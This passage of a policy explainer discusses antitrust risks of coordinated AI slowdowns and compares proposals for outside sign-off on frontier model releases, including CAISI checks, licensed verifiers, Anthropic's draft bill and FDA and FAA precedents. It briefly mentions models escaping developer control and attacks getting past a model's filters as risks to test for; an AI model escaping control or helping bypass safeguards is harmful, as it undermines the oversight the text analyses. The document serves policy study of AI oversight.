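Safety may not be a defence even if a court applies the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a lab's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

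The risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause work on it and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models until the developers had dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions:

- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement.
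- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product.
- The labs sign a formal agreement with each other. A court could treat this as an illegal limit on output.

Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause work, but they are also the best evidence that an agreement exists. In the payoff table, these features would let Heron's developer believe that its rival will wait.

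On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, on behalf of a proposed class of paying users. They alleged that the companies had made an illegal agreement, largely through the public replies to Amodei's essay, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cited the July letter as evidence of earlier coordination. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

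The suit may well fail, because several executives publicly praising the same essay is not obviously an agreement. But it shows what a lab risks by going beyond public praise. It also means that staff who sign an open letter about competitive pressure may be supplying evidence against their employers.

### Requests for an exemption

In a September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). There is no public sign that anyone has granted one.

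OpenAI's Altman, by contrast, said labs didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it.

Antitrust officials from both parties mostly agree with him. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads it now, said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. Labs can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. In a 2014 statement, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said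 that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

These assurances cover much less than a joint pause. The 2014 statement concerns information such as the signature of an attack, and Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily extend to coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing protections for joint research would also help only in part. Heron's developer could probably tell its competitors how someone got past its filters, but it would take a much greater risk by agreeing with them that nobody would release a model before 1 March.

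Kanter also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". That is true of a flaw in one company's product, which the company can fix by itself. But one lab acting alone isn't enough when several labs have models with the same dangerous ability and the hospitals need every lab to withhold it for four months.

Labs can address the unilateralist's curse by sharing test results, which carries less legal risk than agreeing on a release date. A lab that knows four others tested a similar ability and judged it too dangerous to release can reconsider without promising anyone anything. Sharing results with competitors still carries some legal risk, particularly if the results reveal plans for future products. It would also do little about the race between labs, because a lab that knows a release is dangerous may still prefer to go first.

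Several proposals would clarify or change which kinds of collaboration antitrust law allows. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety collaboration as it already protects the sharing of cybersecurity information, or that the two agencies could announce that they will judge such collaboration under the rule of reason. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* offers a narrower bipartisan plan, partly so that American labs can work together against foreign companies that copy their models' abilities. On 23 February 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, according to the Mercatus Center. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance.

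### Would a common pace protect the leaders?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would let the existing ones cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, wrote that if AI matters as much as the leading labs say, a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write its rules while protected by an antitrust waiver.

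This suspicion has some economic logic. If the leading labs all slow down, each can spend less on competing with the others, while customers have no better alternative. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so it can afford a slow year more easily than a start-up that needs to impress investors every few months.

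Incumbents could also quote Qi, whose model implies that more competitors lead to earlier and less safe releases. But Qi assumes that the first lab to release takes the same share of the market however many rivals it has. In a crowded market the first lab might well take a smaller share, and then extra competitors would add less pressure to release early. In its statement, OpenAI supports a competitive industry because, it says, competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

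However, the leaders have the most to lose if progress at the frontier stops, because everyone behind them can catch up. Anthropic made this point in June when it warned that a badly designed slowdown could help the least cautious developers. Whether a joint limit protects the leaders therefore depends on what it limits. Suppose Heron's developer is a year ahead of a small competitor. If every lab has to improve more slowly, the gap stays at about a year or even grows. If no lab may pass a certain level of ability until it has shown adequate safeguards, the gap shrinks while the leader is held at that level.

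In principle, then, OpenAI's ceiling would protect incumbents less than the limits on the rate of progress in Amodei's September essay. But the cost of showing adequate safeguards could reverse this. A large lab can easily pay for a few hundred specialists and thousands of test runs, while a small one might reach the threshold but never be able to afford the testing needed to pass it. A limit that applied only to public releases would also favour the leaders, since it wouldn't cover internal use.

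Gomez's objection about who writes the rules holds even if the labs are sincere. Felstead supports a narrow way for labs to coordinate on safety, but he also opposes a general exemption because it could become cover for ordinary collusion. He considers a statute the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. If the law required developers to stop at a certain threshold, nobody could plausibly accuse those that stopped of conspiring. The labs would still lobby over where to put the threshold, but Cohere and the hospitals could too.

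## What could outside sign-off look like?

If a law requires developers to stop at a threshold, someone still has to judge whether a model has reached it. Regulators have made similar judgements about medicines and aircraft for decades, and in both fields they depend on the manufacturer for most of the evidence. Medicines agencies make the decision themselves, while aviation agencies leave many approvals to the manufacturer's own staff.

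### Medicines and aircraft

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States runs the trials itself and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff check the analysis and inspect some of the trial sites. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it, or within six months for a priority one. If it misses that target, the company still can't sell the medicine. If the FDA refuses approval, it tells the company what is wrong, and the company can supply more evidence, take the dispute to more senior officials or eventually go to court.

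A company that wants to test a new medicine on people notifies the FDA and may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency objects in that time. Selling the medicine, by contrast, requires the agency's approval. A slow regulator therefore holds up sales, which might reach millions of people, but not a small trial that doctors are watching closely.

Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that medicines approved just before the FDA's deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data. A ten-month review would also be far too long for a developer that releases a model every two months, because the developer could finish five successors before an AI regulator decided on the first model.

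The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees judge compliance on its behalf. During development of the 737 MAX, just over 40 FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The company had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

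Investigators for the House transportation committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. A separate panel of aviation regulators from several countries concluded that the FAA had known too little about the software to independently assess how Boeing planned to certify it.

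After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

The inquiries show that delegation fails when the people with delegated authority keep bad news inside the company and the regulator can't find it independently. They don't show that it can never work, since the same system had also produced many very safe aircraft. In June 2026, Amodei chose the FAA as his main model for regulating AI. His version would let private organisations do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them.

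### A mandatory check by CAISI

The simplest proposal would make CAISI's voluntary tests compulsory. OpenAI published a version in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines it provision by provision. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block its release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

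The developer would therefore still decide whether to deploy, with CAISI's results available if they arrived in time. It would have nothing to appeal, because CAISI would not be forbidding anything. A developer that ignored a bad result would mainly risk being held liable later for severe harm. Khan notes that OpenAI states this liability as a single principle without working out the details.

Khan's main objection is that the check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. CAISI would also have to invent some of the tests, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies it will be evaluating. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks, and if it did that first, those laws would be gone before the new rules could work.

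Khan also questions whether the United States needs the private assessors that OpenAI wants for annual audits. She argues that, with only about five frontier labs, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry that would have to be built from nothing.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes a CAISI review that a model would have to pass before its developer could release it. CAISI would consult the intelligence agencies, explain its decisions as openly as practicable and let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before the public. Decisions to block or release would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. The memo doesn't settle what happens if CAISI misses the time limit, but a rule that requires a pass would normally prevent release until CAISI decides. A developer could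 presumably challenge a refusal in court.

Sexton concedes that a president could interfere with sign-off run by the executive branch. But he argues that the government already has a veto in practice, as Fable 5's suspension showed, and that a regular process would at least make its use predictable. He also wants to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

### Licensed private verifiers

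Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed using private firms instead. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The government would license independent verification organisations to check a developer's safety claims and procedures, and the developer would pay for the checks.

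Under the FRONTIER Act, according to Sexton, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then decide whether to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, even while it is still in development. If Heron's verifier found that one attack in five got past the filters, it would have to judge whether this was an imminent catastrophic risk. If so, it would report the finding to the Secretary, who would decide whether to act.

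Supporters hope that private firms would move faster than an agency and limit the White House's influence. Limiting that influence is hard to reconcile with giving the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department suspended Fable 5. Sexton's more basic criticism is that neither text requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. A developer can launch a model before the verifier has finished, and has nothing to appeal until the Secretary issues an order.

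### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the route to a block:

1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically evaluates the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
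2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it reports this to the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model.
4. The judge decides.

The risk must be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people, or about fraud that uses AI.

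The threshold depends on the size of a disaster and, as reported, has no stated minimum probability. A model certain to cause $900 million in damage would fall below it, but one with a 2 per cent chance of causing $2 billion, which is an expected damage of only $40 million, would exceed it if the danger were imminent.

Imminence would be the hardest part to prove in Heron's case. The hospitals might lose several billion dollars in total, but the losses would come from many separate break-ins over several months. Before the release, no known attacker would have chosen a target. The developer's lawyers could argue that nothing was about to happen. By the time the danger was plainly imminent, attackers might already be using the model.

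The draft protects developers from arbitrary treatment. A judge would hear the evidence before the government could stop a model, and the losing side could presumably appeal. Anthropic got neither protection when Fable was suspended. The draft also bars every department, agency or officer outside Commerce from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* notes. That ban alone would not have prevented Fable's suspension, because Commerce had issued the order.

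thezvi reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways. The draft gives officials almost no power to write detailed rules later, and its emergency shutdown power is weaker. Bullock acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they expected a president to abuse them. He thought the draft was better on auditors, whose work would be ongoing and who would have stronger rights to information.

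thezvi judged the bill much more harshly. He thinks Anthropic's policy team put the company's business interests and political risk ahead of safety, by accepting weak enforcement in return for overriding important state laws.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the company's earlier proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. He promised to revise the part on state laws, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino added that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

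### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei outlined what legislation should contain. The version in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers must assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, start using one internally or release one, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or an outside body it approves, must test and audit models. The authorities can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to society is unacceptable.
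3. Developers must admit independent evaluators and give them access close to an employee's.
4. Developers must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of ability without matching safety and security.

Audits would cover the developer's security as well as its models. Amodei suggests that auditors stage cyberattacks to test how well a lab protects its model weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

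Only the fourth principle sets a waiting period. When it ends, the developer may go ahead unless the agency has extended it. The second principle lets officials block a model but doesn't require the developer to wait until the model passes its tests, so the model would presumably stay in use if a test ran late. A developer that objected to a block would rely on the administrative process that Amodei wants the law to define.

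The essay appears to set a lower threshold for a block than the draft bill does. Amodei's phrase, quoted by Stanton, is "an unacceptable risk to the public", which doesn't specify a number. An official could reasonably call a one-in-ten chance of 40 deaths next year unacceptable, but that harm would be too small, and perhaps too distant, to justify a block under the draft bill. Amodei also lists "other key national security risks" among the things to test for. Under his fifth principle, a missing safeguard would be enough for a block, without any forecast of harm.

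Congress could define "unacceptable" with the same figures as the draft, though, which would close much of the gap. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same figures, and the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The draft's important addition is the word "imminent". Under one option in the June framework, an agency could seek a remedy for a "significant" risk of catastrophe, and imminence only made the process faster. So the draft also seems to set a higher bar for government action than the framework it was supposed to turn into law.

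The draft and the essay also differ on state laws. The draft would override some of them, whereas Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Anthropic may have changed its mind between October and the end of November, or its lobbyists may be asking for what they think Congress will pass. Its next draft should make this clearer.

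### Assessment without a launch date

Helen Toner proposes assessing each company's strongest models regularly, perhaps every quarter. The launch would then no longer be the main checkpoint. In Axios, she explains that regular assessments would also cover models that could be misused internally or leak to adversaries before release. Assessors who had followed Heron since it entered internal use would already know its weaknesses as the launch approached. If they needed another week, they wouldn't have to ask an executive to change a public launch date.

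If assessments follow a fixed schedule, a model may reach the public before its first one. Suppose a developer finishes its models at random times and releases each one six weeks later. With assessments every 13 weeks, a new model has a 54 per cent chance (7/13) of being released before it is assessed, even ignoring the time an assessment takes. With assessments every 26 weeks, the chance is 77 per cent. With assessments every four weeks, each model would have at least one before release.

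A law could close this gap by requiring a first assessment before any significantly stronger model goes on sale, but that would bring back the release gate and the pressure to hurry. Toner's approach seems to work best for regular assessments, alongside a short check at launch. It doesn't by itself give anyone the power to act on what the assessors find.

### Evaluators on the inside

Embedded evaluators take Toner's idea further because they can watch a company continuously. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them nearly the same access as employees but, according to thezvi, have not fully provided it. The public can't yet judge how much this matters. An evaluator might do good work without seeing a model's architecture, but would need to see failed safety tests.

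Anthropic's June framework describes more exactly what an independent evaluator could require if the law backed it. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and get reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would then publish a review of the report's rigour, say whether the redactions were appropriate and identify any major claim it disputed. It couldn't reveal confidential information, but the company generally couldn't stop it publishing anything else, including complaints about how the company had treated it.

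Letting an outside evaluator publish her findings is useful, but it doesn't stop a release. Suppose Heron's embedded evaluator learns on Tuesday that one attack in five gets past the filters on a model due to launch on Friday. She can tell the executives and then the public. But the details that would convince sceptics would also help attackers, so she may have to publish a general warning that the company can dispute.

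Her warning would carry more weight if an agency could act on it. Under one of the framework's options, an agency could seek a ban on a company's further releases if the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly. A developer that kept its evaluator away from Heron would risk its next launch. No such law exists, so for now evaluators can only complain or leave.

### The proposals side by side

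The table lists who would make the final decision. Where a proposal leaves a procedure open, the entry gives the most likely result.

| Model or proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | If the check runs late | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | FDA | The maker's trials, which the agency checks | No sale, though a trial may start after 30 days | Senior officials, then the courts |
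| Aviation | FAA, often through the manufacturer's staff | The manufacturer's tests and analysis | No certificate | Senior officials, then the courts |
| OpenAI's CAISI check | Developer | Its own tests and CAISI's | The developer may release | Not needed |
| Sexton's CAISI gate | CAISI | Its own review, with classified information | The model probably waits | Probably the courts |
| FRONTIER Act and Great American AI Act | Secretary of Commerce, after release or before | A private verifier's findings | The model stays in use | Probably the courts |
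| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | A registered evaluator's assessment | The model stays in use | Hearing first, then a higher court |
| Amodei's five principles | Government agency | Tests and audits by the agency or a licensed body | The model probably goes ahead, and the 60–90 day wait ends unless extended | A defined administrative process |
| Toner's regular assessments | Developer, answerable to an agency and the courts | Assessment of its strongest models, perhaps quarterly | Releases continue | Not needed |
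| Embedded evaluators, as they work now | Developer | What the evaluators see inside | Releases continue | Not needed |

Nearly all of the evidence concerns the model and its developer. Sexton proposes early access for defenders, which would help some institutions prepare, but he doesn't make general release depend on their progress. Anthropic's framework covers disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure in a separate part addressed to governments, and notes that these take years to build. Under any of these proposals, Heron could be approved for release while the hospitals still needed four months to prepare.

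### When the evaluator is late

Suppose five developers each finish a frontier model every two months, for a total of 2.5 models a month, and CAISI can test two a month, roughly its average pace so far. If developers can release a model when CAISI misses its deadline, at least one model in five goes out without a completed test. If the model has to wait instead, the queue grows by one every two months. After a year, six models are waiting, and a developer that joins the queue waits about three months for testing to start. The queue would not grow if CAISI could test three models a month, so its budget may matter as much as its legal powers.

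Each default also gives someone a reason to delay the review. If a developer can release its model when the review runs late, it gains by handing over its documents slowly. The law could stop the clock until the documents are complete, but then the two sides would argue about what counts as complete. If the developer must instead wait for the review to finish, a government can block models without giving a reason by leaving CAISI short of staff.

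A compromise could draw on the FDA's two defaults. If Heron's evaluator missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead with a restricted release to the hospitals' supplier and similar firms, whose access it could revoke. General release could follow after a further fixed period, but the developer could not publish the weights until the evaluator had made a decision. This would not remove the incentives for delay, but a mistake would do less harm, because the default would allow only what the developer could largely undo.

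Delay is more dangerous under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, because the model may already be in use. Under the draft, the evaluator has 72 hours to report after it completes its assessment, so it could find a serious flaw on day 10 of a 60-day assessment and not report it until day 63. Only then would Commerce decide whether to go to court. The FAA made a similar mistake after the first crash, when officials had an alarming estimate but the aircraft kept flying.

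Anthropic's June framework would let an agency impose a temporary restriction at once when a catastrophe is imminent. The restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. In Fable's case, a judge would have had to look at Amazon's report by a set date. The developer would still lose some revenue if the alarm proved false, but it would know how long the restriction could last without a judge's approval.

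### When the evaluator depends on the lab

Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator that finds too many problems can still lose the next contract. Suppose five licensed firms could assess Heron. Three would flag its weak filters 90 per cent of the time, and the other two 30 per cent of the time. The chance of a warning is 66 per cent if the government assigns a firm at random, but only 30 per cent if the developer picks a lenient one. The lenient firms would also win more business, so the strict ones would have to lower their standards or close.

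The FDA also takes money from the companies it judges, through fees that cover nearly half of its budget. But a drug company pays for its application whether or not the drug is approved, and it can't take the application to a more lenient agency. This suggests that letting companies choose their evaluators may do more damage than letting them pay for the evaluation. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and making them wait before taking a job at a lab. The published accounts of the October draft mention only the rule that payment can't depend on the result.

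In serious cases, the government could assign two firms at random. If their judgements were independent, the chance that at least one flagged Heron's filters would rise to about 91 per cent. It would rise less if both used the developer's own tests.

Evaluators can also depend on a lab for knowledge. The FAA could not properly question Boeing's software because it learned about the software mainly from Boeing. OpenAI's plan for CAISI to develop its methods with the labs carries a similar risk, though CAISI may have little choice until it has enough specialists of its own.

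An evaluator's lack of independence does the most harm when the decision relies on a single report. Cimino wrote that the Commerce Department should be able to go to court with the backing of an independent evaluator's assessment. That would give a developer some protection from a hostile president. But if the evaluator is lenient, the case may never reach a judge, and the judge's independence wouldn't help.

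A government evaluator would not rely on the lab for contracts, but the president could replace its director or cut its budget. Sexton's gate is therefore most exposed to political pressure, and private verifiers to commercial pressure. Congress could reduce both by letting CAISI and a randomly assigned private firm each take a case to the judge, so that neither could block a case against a dangerous model by declining to bring one. This would also lead to more mistaken cases against safe models, and the judge would need enough technical help to recognise them.
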